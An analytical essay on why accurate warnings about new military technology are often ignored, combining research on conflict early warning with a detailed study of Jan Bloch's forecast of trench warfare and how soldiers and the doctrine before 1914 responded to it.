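# Why accurate warnings about transformative military technology go unheeded

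## What has to happen before a warning is acted on

People have often predicted fairly accurately what a new weapon would do in war. Jan Bloch, a financier from Warsaw, forecast the deadlock of trench warfare more than a decade before 1914, and others gave early warnings about submarines, aircraft, the bombing of cities and nuclear weapons. Governments and armed services mostly did not do what the warners advised. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have tried to explain why, and their work is newly useful now that many people are warning about the dangers of artificial intelligence.

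A warning can fail because its recipients doubt it, or because a recipient who believes it isn't allowed to act. *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) describes how some senior ministers in the European Union warned their colleagues about Russian intentions in Ukraine. Many of the colleagues discounted the warnings, partly because they suspected the ministers of national bias. Stronger evidence might have persuaded them. Twenty years earlier, the commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda received secret intelligence of a plot to commit genocide. According to *Preventing the Bloodbath* (Dorn and Matloff), he found it convincing enough to start planning an intervention, but his superiors restrained him.

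### Forecasts, extrapolations and warnings

A forecast states what will or may happen, without giving advice. An extrapolation is a forecast made by extending a measured trend, such as predicting that the next generation of rifles will fire faster because each earlier generation did. A warning is a forecast of harm addressed to someone who could act, with an explicit or implied call to act. A prediction about rifles that is only a forecast in an engineering journal may be a warning in a letter to a minister of war.

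By Solomon's definition in *Warnings* (1995), a person who warns intends both to point out a danger and to say how to reduce exposure to it. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that a warning also transfers some responsibility to recipients, who may never have asked for it and may read the warning as an attempt to deflect blame. A general risks little by leaving a forecast unread, but he can be blamed for ignoring a warning on file, so he has some reason to dislike it before he has weighed its contents.

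*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) divides the content of a warning into claims about knowledge (this is going to happen), relevance (it matters to you) and action (you should do the following). Real warnings mix these in varying amounts. Many documents later called warnings contain only the claim about knowledge, so readers at the time had to work out for themselves why it mattered and what to do.

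### Four stages and their arithmetic

A warning has its intended effect only if the recipient notices it, believes it, judges that it requires a change, and acts in time. It can fail at any of these stages, so a recipient may know of a warning and believe it but still not heed it. *More About Foresight*, Meyer's 2011 King's College London summary of findings, uses nearly the same sequence, measuring a warning's impact by whether recipients noticed, accepted, prioritized and reacted to it.

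Most experts underestimate how hard it is to get officials to notice a warning. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, writes that warnings are rare in an expert's working life, while senior officials receive them from every side, usually with a request for money. Officials learn to look for what the person warning them stands to gain, which also makes them harder to convince.

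A recipient who believes a warning may still see no reason to change anything, perhaps because existing plans seem to cover the danger or every alternative looks worse. British officials in early 2020 knew that China and Italy had imposed lockdowns. According to a Reuters account that Meyer cites, they at first considered such measures inconceivable for Britain and did not examine them in depth. A recipient may also act too late. In *Worse, Not Better?*, Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011) fault the European Union for failing to mobilise preventive action over Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003, and for generally tending to focus on managing crises that have already broken out.

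The stages form a chain, so the chance of action is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(action in time) = P(notice) × P(belief, given notice) × P(judging a change necessary, given belief) × P(acting in time, given that judgement)

Suppose a warning has a 70% chance of passing each of the four stages. Its chance of passing all four is about 24%, so roughly three warnings in four fail. If the evidence is so good that every recipient who notices the warning believes it, the overall chance rises only to about 34%. Further evidence cannot raise it any higher while the other three stages stay the same. For an even chance of action, each stage would have to succeed about 84% of the time.

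Nobody has measured these probabilities for real warnings, and 0.7 is only an illustration. How much evidence can do depends on where the weak point lies:

| Case | Notice | Belief | Change judged necessary | Action in time | Chance of action | Chance if belief were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages equal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Belief is the weak point | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
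| Action is the weak point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

An observer who saw only the outcomes could not tell the last two cases apart, because in both about 93 warnings in 100 are not acted on. But convincing everyone would make action ten times as likely in one case and hardly more likely in the other.

The calculation assumes that a warner can raise belief without changing the other factors, which is doubtful. Very strong evidence may also persuade recipients that they must change course, in which case the gain is larger than the table shows. The gain can also be smaller, because the people whom only overwhelming evidence will convince may be those least inclined to change, and because gathering the evidence takes time, which lowers the chance of acting before the harm arrives. Brante and colleagues add that failure at one stage tends to cause failure at the next, and that later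 stages also affect earlier ones, since decision-makers who do not tell analysts what they need to know, and when, get less useful forecasts.

Much work on early warning has treated belief as the only obstacle to action. Woocher (2008) observes in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* that developers of early-warning systems for armed conflict put most of their effort into better indicators and implicitly assumed that more accurate forecasts would bring faster action. The forecasts improved, but the developers kept complaining that decision-makers made too little use of them.

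### The parts of accuracy

A warning about a weapon can be accurate in four ways. The warner may be right about the weapon's performance, such as its range, speed or rate of fire. He may be right about its effect in war, which is harder because it depends on numbers, tactics and the enemy's response. He may be right about the timing. And he may be right in his political conclusion about what governments will or should do. An engineer with excellent grounds for a claim about performance has no special authority on politics, and a warner can easily be right on one count and wrong on another. Bloch, for example, described the deadlock well but also argued that war between great powers had become impracticable, and the great powers later went to war.

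Researchers who study conflict warnings draw similar distinctions. Woocher separates estimates of a threat's magnitude and timing from analysis of its nature. Meyer found many warnings vague or hedged, and urges experts to be more precise about likelihood, timing, scale and the nature of the consequences. In Rwanda, earlier ethnic massacres had killed people in the thousands, and Woocher suggests that this figure may have kept forecasts low before the genocide of 1994, which killed 800,000. Someone who warned in 1993 of another massacre on the old scale would have identified the nature of the danger but underestimated its size by a factor of a hundred or more. Warnings can also overestimate the size of a threat. Swine flu did reach Britain in 2009, but it was much milder than expected, and critics accused the government of overreacting.

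Different parts of a warning's accuracy matter at different stages. Claims about a weapon's performance and effect mostly influence whether the recipient believes the warning. An error in timing undermines action even when everyone agrees about the danger. The political conclusion matters most when the recipient decides whether to change course, and a soldier who rejects it may still accept every figure about the weapon. Counting him as a disbeliever would be a mistake, and so would crediting a warner with foreseeing a whole war because he was right about the rifle.

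### Unwilling recipients or unpersuasive warnings?

Researchers who study warnings about war and mass killing disagree about the stage at which warnings usually fail, but many blame the recipients. Dorn and Matloff argue in *Preventing the Bloodbath* that preventing the Rwandan genocide required intelligence, a capacity to intervene and the political will to use both. They believed that the intelligence and capacity existed in rudimentary form, but the will was missing. Monnier, Benett and colleagues argue similarly in *Warning Without Response* that present-day systems provide good enough evidence, but institutions have the wrong incentives and little tolerance for risk. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024) praises the way the Union combines statistical forecasts with diplomatic and intelligence analysis, but finds a weakness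 at a later stage, where no mechanism ensures sustained preventive action.

Meyer had doubts about this account. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he wondered whether decision-makers could have completely ignored the warnings if they had really been so plentiful, timely and good. He and his colleagues proposed treating a warning as an attempt at persuasion, whose success depends on who makes it, who receives it and what else is going on.

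In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto examined four conflicts in depth: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003–04, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They compared three states that received warnings (the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany) and three international organisations that did (the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). They chose these six as a "best case" because all had committed themselves to preventing conflict (*Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations*, 2019). For the part of the study on journalism, the three researchers analysed how newspapers had warned about eight crises, surveyed analysts, and interviewed correspondents, editors, officials and NGO staff (*Outside-In Warnings*, 2019).

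The most disputed finding by Meyer and his colleagues concerns Rwanda. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) reports that when they re-examined the sources other scholars cite as ignored warnings, most contained no actual warning. The documents held indications of trouble, but the picture was more ambiguous than later writers allowed. They attribute part of the over-counting to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Beyond Rwanda, too, most of the analysis that reached decision-makers was not presented as a warning, or the warning was heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting, according to the book's last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019).

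They also found that a warning's source mattered more than its content. In the 2011 summary from King's College London, the most influential warners were senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom the recipients saw as like themselves, with a similar outlook and some personal connection. Articles in quality newspapers by journalists with a record on the subject ranked second, followed by the conflict parties themselves and organisations such as the International Crisis Group. Good content could add to a warning's impact, but only warnings from certain sources had a chance of being noticed. Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011) reports a discussion of the findings at which the media scholar Piers Robinson objected that journalists are poor providers of early warning because of danger, the cost of insurance and a news cycle that favours what is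 happening over what might happen.

The warnings about Darfur show how much well-placed officials can achieve, and how much work it takes. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) follows Andrew Natsios, then head of the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the senior UN official in Sudan. Both had credibility, which proved necessary but not always sufficient. Their impact varied over time and between organisations, and it depended on repeated attempts, new channels and some willingness to risk their careers. Kapila eventually went on BBC radio. The four-stage calculation suggests why persistence helps. If one attempt has a 0.24 chance of success, three independent attempts have a 0.56 chance that at least one succeeds. Three memoranda to the same suspicious official are not independent, which is a reason to try another route.

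Governments can also respond differently to warnings about the same danger. Before the Georgian war of August 2008, EU member states differed considerably in how far they noticed warnings, accepted them and mobilised in response. Warnings a few months earlier about Abkhazia, one of Georgia's two breakaway regions, had some success, but those about South Ossetia, where the war began, had less. *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019) attributes the variation to member states' existing threat perceptions and policy preferences, and to the warners' track records and suspected national biases. In the Ukrainian case, the warnings were few and late, and they competed with other crises for attention.

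*When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* identifies six main factors that affect whether a warning is heeded: how hard the particular case is to diagnose, how much the recipient has at stake in the country, how capable and credible the warners inside government are, whether a small group of highly credible outsiders takes up the cause, how many other problems compete for attention, and which way existing policy leans. At least three of the six (the stake, the competing problems and the existing policy) describe the recipient's situation. The book therefore leaves decision-makers with some of the blame, even though it is presented as a challenge to those who blame them.

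King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union* calls it simplistic to blame a lack of political will when warnings go unheeded, and "plain wrong" in the case of Rwanda. The Rwanda claim probably goes too far, because some warnings were explicit. US diplomats in Kigali cabled Washington about possible ethnic violence as early as August 1992, according to Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda?*. The New Republic recounts that in early 1994 the UN commander, Roméo Dallaire, told his superiors that any spark could have catastrophic consequences, and the Belgian foreign ministry wrote to the United Nations that failure to strengthen his force could end in a "new bloodbath". The Belgian letter names a harm, an addressee and a remedy, so it is a warning by any definition. But both the letter and Dallaire's report were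 vague about scale, and a reader in New York could have believed them and pictured a massacre of the kind Rwanda had already suffered. The evidence therefore fits a failure of will at the top, a failure to convey how bad things would be, or both.

Meyer has since moved some way towards the other camp. In *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he argues that the quality of analysis matters, but that decision-makers' receptivity and willingness to use it matter more. One of his examples is a 2020 assessment in which the German foreign intelligence service judged a second Taliban emirate the most likely longer-term outcome in Afghanistan. The paper is about long-range strategic analysis, whereas the book dealt mostly with warnings of particular conflicts. Recipients therefore seem to be a larger part of the problem when warnings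 are longer-range.

All four conflicts in the book ended in mass violence, so it cannot show how often equally forceful warnings turned out to be false. Warnings about new weapons also differ from warnings about foreign wars. They are mostly long-range, and the people who receive them have made different commitments. The book's six recipients had promised to prevent wars, but armies and navies have not promised to give up methods that somebody tells them are obsolete. Their officers are also the recognised experts on the subject of the warning. If recipients listen chiefly to people of their own sort, a civilian who wrote to generals about the effects of rifle fire started at a disadvantage, however good his figures were.

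## Jan Bloch's forecast of trench war and how soldiers received it

Bloch became influential in the Russian empire through banking and the railways, then left business and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. In 1899 the English journalist W. T. Stead published the last volume, which summarises the rest, with a long conversation with Bloch at the front. Stead chose the English title and called the conversation a "free rendering", so the wording of some of Bloch's boldest sentences may be Stead's. In the same year, Stead published a conversation with Bloch, *Has War Become Impossible?*, in his magazine, the Review of Reviews.

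### From the magazine rifle to famine

Bloch's *Is War Now Impossible?* is about a war between great powers, either France against Germany or the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia. He excluded colonial campaigns and wars between small states.

Bloch's argument starts with the rifle. In 1870 a soldier loaded one round at a time, and his bullet climbed high and came down steeply. At a range of 650 yards, it was low enough to hit a standing man over only 30 to 35 yards of its flight. The magazine rifles of the 1890s held several rounds and, by Bloch's figures, fired twelve times as fast. Their smaller, faster bullets also flew nearly flat. A bullet from the 6 mm Mannlicher stayed low enough to hit a man anywhere along 750 yards, more than twenty times the earlier distance. A frightened recruit who held his rifle level would hit whatever stood in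 the way.

Smokeless powder made this worse for the attacker. The old powder had covered battlefields in thick smoke. With the new powder, defenders could see their targets, while attackers saw men fall without knowing where the shots came from. Artillery had also improved, above all in its use of shrapnel shells, which burst in the air and scatter bullets over the ground below. Such a shell threw 37 pieces in 1870 and 340 by the 1890s.

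Attackers had to cross the ground in front of a trench with their whole bodies exposed. The men in the trench showed only their heads and hands, about an eighth of their height, so Bloch put the attackers' danger at eight times the defenders'. Using figures from a Russian general, Skugarevski, he calculated the result of an assault by 400 men on a trench held by 100. After the last 225 paces, 74 attackers would remain. French statisticians reckoned that an attacker needed eight times the defenders' numbers to reach the trench with equal strength. Bloch concluded that everybody would dig in. Armies already issued digging tools, and a company could make cover for a firing line 250 paces long in two and a quarter hours.

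Bloch thought that fortresses and millions of men would close the European frontiers too tightly for an army blocked by trenches to go round them. His model was Plevna, a Bulgarian town where Turkish troops behind improvised earthworks had held up a Russian army for months in 1877. He expected that after a terrible first slaughter, commanders would stop trying to close with the enemy, and the two armies would sit opposite each other while the people at home struggled to supply them. He cited Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian armies to victory in 1870, as saying that such a war could not be decided in less than two years.

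Bloch considered his economic argument the most important. The two alliances would mobilise about ten million men. At eight shillings a day each, their upkeep would cost £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, more than the £1,250 million that all the wars in Europe between 1815 and 1878 had cost. Without imported wheat, Germany would have had no bread for 102 days of 1895, and mobilisation would take away the men who brought in the harvest. Government bonds and other securities would lose a quarter to a half of their value, and governments would print money. Hunger would come first to the industrial districts, which were already the most socialist. Bloch expected famine and bankruptcy to end the war, with revolution likely to follow, and he thought the winners would suffer along with the losers.

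Hardly anyone in government was studying this. Bloch knew of one attempt, by a French minister named Burdeau, who appointed a committee of economists to find out how the population would get food in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the inquiry stopped.

### Testing the numbers

Bloch told Stead that French artillery was at least 116 times deadlier than in 1870. Stead asked how that could be, since the guns presumably did not fire 116 times as fast. Bloch answered that the fire was at least five times as deadly and two or three times as fast, which made a battery twelve to fifteen times as powerful. Multiplying five by two or three gives ten to fifteen, and both ranges are far below 116.

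The missing factor is the growth in the number of French guns, from 780 to 4,512, which Bloch includes only towards the end of *Is War Now Impossible?*. There he takes each gun as twenty times more effective than in 1870 and multiplies by that growth. The figure of 116 is therefore the increase in effectiveness of the whole French artillery, and it rests on a higher estimate for each gun than the one he gave Stead. With the lower estimate, the total is between 69 and 87. Men under fire from a single battery faced an increase of about twelvefold.

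Several other figures shrink in the same way. Using statistics from a Prussian general, Rohne, Bloch estimated that 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards against a fortified position would suffer 10,330 hits from shell fragments and bullets, and concluded that every one of them might be struck. But some men would be hit twice or three times and others not at all. If the hits fell at random, the share of men hit at least once would be

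1 − e^(−10,330/10,000) ≈ 0.64

No force would keep advancing after losing 64% of its men, so the attack would still fail even with the correction. But the correction shows how readily Bloch chose the most alarming interpretation of a number.

Modern rifles also showed a smaller advantage in a real war than on the testing range. Bloch quoted an index by a Professor Gebler that rated the French and German rifles of the 1890s at more than four times the effectiveness of the German rifle of 1871. In the Chilean civil war of 1891, by Bloch's own account, a company with modern rifles disabled 82 of the enemy and a company with obsolete ones disabled 34. That ratio is 2.4, roughly half of the index's figure.

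The casualty projections in *Is War Now Impossible?* are the weakest part of the book. Bloch reasons that because artillery caused losses of 9% in 1870, guns twenty times as effective would cause losses of 180%. He admits that such results look absurd but keeps them as a sign that armies now owned enough weapons to destroy themselves several times over. The multiplication is valid only if soldiers stand in the open as they did in 1870, and Bloch had already explained why they wouldn't.

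These errors might damage the main conclusion where it concerns the assault on the trench. If Skugarevski's defenders hit only half as many men as he calculated, 237 of the 400 attackers reach the trench, more than twice the number defending it, and the assault probably succeeds. Bloch's case for stalemate therefore depended on the defenders' fire staying close to its theoretical strength, and an attacker who found a way to reduce that fire could hope to get across. Bloch knew that soldiers disagreed about this. After several pages of their opinions on infantry attack, he called them a series of "hopeless contradictions" that only a war could resolve.

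### How the forecast turned out

| Part of the forecast | What Bloch expected | What happened in 1914–18 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Every soldier digs in | Trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea before the end of 1914 | Right |
| Stalemate | No breakthrough, and commanders soon stop attacking | The Western Front hardly moved until 1918, but commanders kept attacking | Right about the front, wrong about the commanders |
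| Duration | Two years at least | Four years and three months | Right |
| Casualties | Slaughter at first, then more deaths from hunger and sickness than from battle | Around nine million soldiers died, and in the west weapons killed far more of them than disease | Right about the scale, wrong about the pattern |
| Economic collapse | Food and credit fail, and hunger decides the war | Hunger weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, but governments financed four years of war | Right direction, much too fast |
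| Revolution | Socialist risings, with Western Europe most at risk | Revolutions in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, none in Britain or France | Half right |
| Eastern front | Fortified lines hold, and Russia endures best | Armies moved hundreds of miles, and Russia collapsed first | Mostly wrong |
| Indirect artillery fire | Opposing batteries destroy one another | Guns firing from cover dominated the battlefield | Missed |
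| "Impossible" | Great powers can no longer wage war except as suicide | They waged it, and four empires fell | Wrong as a prediction, partly right as a description |

Bloch's forecast was wrong about commanders. He thought that one or two massacres would persuade generals to stop attacking, and that the war would then become a siege with little fighting. Instead, generals kept attacking for years, and most of the deaths that Bloch is now famous for predicting came in those offensives.

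Bloch misjudged the artillery because he pictured the guns in view of the enemy. By Rohne's figures, 100 sharpshooters could put a battery out of action in four minutes at 1,100 yards, and the opposing guns would destroy whatever the riflemen spared. Indirect fire, in which gunners shoot from behind a hill at targets they cannot see while an observer corrects their aim, removed most of that danger. Bloch mentioned that armies would bring up mortars and siege guns against trenches, but he didn't see how much difference they would make. He also accepted an estimate that capturing a modern fortress would take 120 days, although he had set out the views of a General von Sauer, who argued that modern artillery would make quick captures possible. In August 1914 German heavy howitzers helped to take all the forts of Liège in less than two weeks.

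Bloch correctly identified the economic pressures of war but underestimated what governments could do about them. He foresaw forced loans and paper money, but treated them as symptoms of collapse. Loans, taxes, inflation and rationing instead kept the war going. By 1917 Britain alone was spending more in a year, at inflated prices, than the £1,460 million that Bloch thought might be too much for five powers together.

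Bloch's most instructive error was about Russia. He reasoned that a country that exported four million tons of grain a year could hardly starve, and he rated the Russian army above the French in both attack and defence. In 1917 bread shortages in Petrograd helped to bring down the Tsar. The country as a whole still had grain, but too little of it reached the cities. Bloch had described this danger himself, in which armies take over the railways and industrial towns go short of food. He had even mentioned Russia in passing, but he still exempted his own country from the conclusion.

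Later writers have been more generous to Bloch, though hindsight has made his forecast look more accurate and more unusual than it was. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* quotes the strategist J. F. C. Fuller, who called Bloch's description of modern battle exact, and the historian Correlli Barnett, who wrote that only Bloch had predicted a long war of attrition. But Bloch took his two-year minimum from Moltke, and he named a Russian authority, Leer, who also expected a war lasting years.

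### St Petersburg and The Hague

Bloch's first military readers seem to have liked the book. He told Stead that the Tsar, at his request, had referred it to the Minister of War for a council of experts to examine. The council found some mistakes, which it thought unavoidable in so large a work, and recommended that all staff officers have a copy. Bloch reported serious disagreement only from General Dragomirov, a veteran who believed that cold steel would always decide battles and condemned the book's treatment of the bayonet.

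This is Bloch's own account, in Stead's free rendering, and it doesn't show that any staff officer changed a plan. The council also reported to the Tsar, so it was unlikely to condemn a book that supported his government's call for an international peace conference, which met at The Hague in 1899. The experts added that no other book could contribute so much to the conference's success.

The conference was the Tsar's project, and Bloch had no official seat at it, so History Today goes too far in crediting him with organising it. He wanted it to set up an inquiry in which soldiers and economists from the great powers would examine his facts, together or in separate committees, and say whether war could still settle anything. He was confident they would conclude that it could not. The delegates agreed on laws of war and a permanent court of arbitration, but did not limit armaments or set up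 the inquiry.

Bloch also claimed that he had discussed his conclusions with officers in many countries and found little disagreement about what a future war would be like. When Stead asked whether the officers agreed that war had become impossible, Bloch said that was too much to expect, since it would put them out of work. Civilian reviewers could be just as receptive to his technical claims. In November 1899 The Spectator repeated his claim that the rifle of the near future would be forty times as effective as the French rifle of 1870, and saw no reason to doubt it.

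### The London debate of 1901

By then Britain was at war with the Boer republics of South Africa, whose riflemen shot from well-hidden trenches. The war made Bloch topical and some officers angry with him. In the spring of 1901 a Colonel Maude argued in the National Review that Bloch had done the army more harm than the enemy had. The Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901) summarises his argument that British troops attacked splendidly in the first battles, but that newspapers, alarmed by the losses, then printed Bloch's theories at length. Reinforcements read this "nerve-destroying trash" on the voyage out, he claimed, and the men began taking cover when they should have pressed on. In his account, 300 Boers once held up a brigade of 3,000.

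Maude blamed this on a failure of nerve. Bloch could have cited the same incident as proof that he was right, and the newspaper's summary doesn't show which of them was. Maude complained that soldiers had believed the warning. He thought an army wins by its capacity to bear losses, so even an accurate warning about losses could weaken it.

Bloch faced his critics at the Royal United Service Institution in London on 24 June 1901. According to History Today, somebody else read his paper in English, and it was so long that the Institution needed two more meetings for the questions and replies. Many of his examples came from South Africa. At Paardeberg, in February 1900, entrenched Boers lost only 179 men. At Spion Kop, a month earlier, the British could not dig into the rocky ground and lost about 1,500. Four months of bombardment at Ladysmith killed or wounded no more than 250 people behind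 the British defences. Bloch answered the common objection that the Germans would attack in greater numbers by saying that greater masses would only suffer a greater defeat.

Colonel Downing of the Royal Artillery made the best technical point against Bloch. He said that guns support an attack by keeping down the defenders' fire, which they can do without hitting anyone. Bloch had judged artillery by the number of people it killed, so his figure for Ladysmith didn't measure this effect. If shelling makes half the men in a trench keep their heads down while the attackers advance, Skugarevski's arithmetic changes a great deal. Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked how many guns that would take. Armies eventually learned to do it with barrages that moved forward just ahead of the infantry, but in the first years of the First World War they had neither the shells nor the methods, and their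 attacks mostly failed.

The chairman, Major General Sir Frederick Maurice, said that shutting up men "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them. Paardeberg supports his view. The Boers there beat off an infantry assault but later surrendered because the British had surrounded them. But an army can surround an enemy only if it can get round him, and Bloch had told the meeting that the fortifications on Europe's frontiers would leave almost no way to do so. He was right about the Western Front from the autumn of 1914, after several weeks of manoeuvre in the open, so Maurice's objection failed for the war Bloch was talking about.

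Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle made the soundest objection, which was to Bloch's political conclusion. He pointed out that huge casualties had not stopped wars before, and said he would not believe that weapons could end war until someone produced a force able to destroy whole armies at once, like the imaginary energy "Vril" in a novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Stead had raised the same novel with Bloch two years earlier.

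Colonel Graves complained that Bloch had "simply wiped the floor with us cavalry". He said that war was more than a matter of ballistics and that the cavalry had a great future. The general remark is fair, since morale, ground and leadership all affect a battle, but it was a weak answer to Bloch because it gave no reason to think that horsemen could survive fire that stopped men on foot. Graves's confidence need not have been stupid, because an officer could believe in the future of the cavalry without relying on the charge. After the Boer War, the cavalry replaced its carbines with a longer-range rifle and adopted tactics that included fighting on foot. Badsey (2007) argues that the usual picture of reactionary British cavalry officers depends on a partisan reading of that war.

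Major General Webber responded mostly with prejudice. He denounced "namby-pamby so-called humanitarianism" and accused Bloch of wanting peace at any price. Even if that had been true, it would not have affected whether men could cross 300 yards of open ground under rifle fire.

Bloch was just as rude about soldiers. In *The Experts in War*, an article for the National Review, he wrote that English military men had judged the problems of the Boer War no better than civilians, and that military training was "antagonistic to original thought". He may have been partly right, but he needed officers to agree with him, and criticizing them this way was a poor way to persuade them.

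### What the word "impossible" cost

Most readers misunderstood what Bloch meant by calling war "impossible". When Stead pressed him, he explained that a modern state could not expect to defeat its adversary on the battlefield, and that war was therefore impossible "except at the price of suicide". He agreed that this might be a more accurate statement of his thesis. In his preface he was more careful still, conceding that war could break out suddenly, even against the wishes of those who took part in it. But he also told Stead flatly that there would be no war in the future, and near the end of *Is War Now Impossible?* he reviewed Europe's quarrels and found none likely to cause a great war.

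Calling war "impossible" made Bloch an easy target, because Fremantle could refute the word without disputing any of his claims about rifles or trenches. It also obscured the warning soldiers could have used, which was that if they fought, they would be stuck in trenches for years. An army that believed this might have stored more shells, ordered heavier guns or planned its food supply, but it had no reason to prepare for a war that it was told would not happen. Stead noticed the difficulty at once and asked whether the argument didn't assume that war was possible after all.

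Bloch also addressed his remedy to the wrong people. He wanted governments to investigate the question and then settle their disputes by arbitration. The officers in London could do neither. They had to be ready to fight if a government ordered them to, and he offered them no workable method of attack because he believed none existed. In terms of the four stages, soldiers noticed the warning and many of them believed much of it. They stopped heeding it at the stage of deciding what should change, because Bloch proposed giving up war, the activity they were responsible for.

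The effect of Bloch's pacifist aim is harder to assess. It exposed him to attacks like Webber's and gave readers a reason to suspect his numbers, some of which deserved suspicion. But he was not a pacifist in the sense Webber implied. Cooper, a historian of the European peace movement, counts him among its main analysts of war and notes that the movement's Continental thinkers had little sympathy for rejecting all war. The cause also helped him by bringing him Stead, an English translation and a hearing before the Hague conference. A purely technical study by a retired banker might have reached far fewer people.

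Bloch's civilian status mattered less than it seems, because he admitted that he had no first-hand authority and took almost all his military evidence from soldiers, including Rohne, Skugarevski and the French artillery specialist Langlois. But he was badly placed to judge which of their figures would hold in battle, and his weakness on heavy artillery gave gunners an excuse to ignore the rest of his argument. His background was an advantage when he dealt with food and credit.

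Some soldiers with no peace campaign behind them made similar arguments, and History Today mentions two from France. Captain Émile Mayer asked in 1890 whether the growing power of artillery now gave the advantage to the defence, and Colonel Grouard advised France to let the enemy move first and then strike back at a well-chosen point. In 1914 the French army instead attacked at once and suffered appalling losses. The comparison with Bloch is imperfect because neither man was very senior. Still, if professional officers could not get their own army to listen to the case for the defensive, Bloch would probably have failed even if he had been a soldier and had given his book a more modest title.

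## Why armies answered firepower with plans to attack

The officers who planned the attacks of 1914 knew roughly what Bloch knew about rifles and shrapnel. Echevarria (1998) notes in *Tomorrow's Army* that reports, official histories and professional books written between 1870 and 1914 described a "deadly zone" of 1,000 metres or more in front of a defender. The writers thought this zone would very likely rule out attacks over open ground, and many expected battles to resemble sieges. In Echevarria's reading, Bloch's picture of war differed little from theirs, except that he concluded war itself would cease.

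Professional officers found it hard to accept that nobody could cross the deadly zone. If that were true, no army could win a decisive victory, and war would consist of wearing the enemy down. The officers regarded such a war as a failure of arms or of generalship, so they treated the zone as a tactical problem and wrote their solution into doctrine, an armed service's official teaching on how to fight.

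### Crossing the deadly zone

By 1914 the infantry regulations of Britain, France, Germany and the United States prescribed much the same attack. The men were to spread out into open order, so that a shell or a burst of bullets would hit fewer of them, and go forward in short rushes from cover to cover. As they got closer, they would turn every available rifle, machine gun and field gun on one stretch of the defence. Once they had fire superiority, meaning the defenders could no longer shoot back effectively, they would charge.

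Open order made it harder for officers to command. Bruce Gudmundsson describes in HistoryNet how the German army learned this. Under its 1888 regulations, a platoon of 80 men stayed in a dense column, within earshot of its officer. In 1902, impressed by reports from South Africa, German infantry tried creeping forward as individuals, as the Boers did. A platoon then spread across about 300 metres, and a battalion's twelve platoons across 3,000 metres or more. Officers could not control their men, and by the autumn of 1903 many units had gone back to columns.

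A German attack on Russian troops in East Prussia on 8 September 1914 suggests how dangerous it was to advance in columns. Fifteen companies, totaling 2,250 men, advanced in open order and lost 25. The commander of a sixteenth company disobeyed orders and sent his 150 men forward in three dense columns. Half of them died, three times the losses of the other fifteen companies combined. That company may have faced the heaviest fire, but its formation probably explains much of the difference.

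Dispersal also made morale more important. Without the watching officer and close comrades he had in a column, a soldier lying alone behind a bank had to decide several times to get up under fire. Many of these soldiers would be reservists, whom officers worried about. Koenigsberg's *Review Essay of Military Strategy*, which draws on Michael Howard's essay "Men Against Fire", quotes the German writer Wilhelm Balck, who feared in 1911 that rising living standards were strengthening the instinct of self-preservation. The emphasis on morale was thus partly a reasonable response to the new weapons. Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, published by 1914-1918-Online, adds that morale still mattered greatly in the war that followed.

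Some officers went much further and argued that better firearms favoured the attacker. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) reproduces a proof offered by Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus rises to 10,000.

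But a bullet matters only if it hits somebody. Bloch had put an attacker's exposure at eight times that of a man in a trench. Let *r* be the number of rounds each man fires a minute and *p* the chance that a defender's bullet hits an attacker, so that an attacker's bullet has a chance of *p*/8. Then, each minute:

hits on attackers = 1,000 × r × p = 1,000rp

hits on defenders = 2,000 × r × p/8 = 250rp

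The attackers lose four men for every defender lost, and a tenfold rise in the rate of fire makes them lose men ten times as fast. Foch also assumed in his calculation that the attackers would fire constantly, but they would spend some of the time running.

The regulations were more sensible than this, but they rested on military writers' mistaken belief that fire superiority would be enough to prevent a stalemate. Echevarria argues that because of this belief, the writers never fully developed ways to deal with a defence several lines deep, or to exploit a gap once attackers had made one. Peacetime training could not expose the mistake, since armies held no large-scale manoeuvres with live ammunition.

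### Lessons from South Africa and Manchuria

The British army had the most recent experience of failed attacks and the strongest reasons to learn from the Boer War. *Building the Old Contemptibles* (Risio, 2005) traces the reforms that followed. Lord Roberts, who had commanded in South Africa, oversaw a complete rewrite of doctrine, beginning with the manual *Combined Training* in 1902. The army now taught each infantryman to shoot, move and use cover without waiting for orders. Risio considers the force that went to France in 1914 far superior to the one of 1899, but no better or worse than comparable German or French units.

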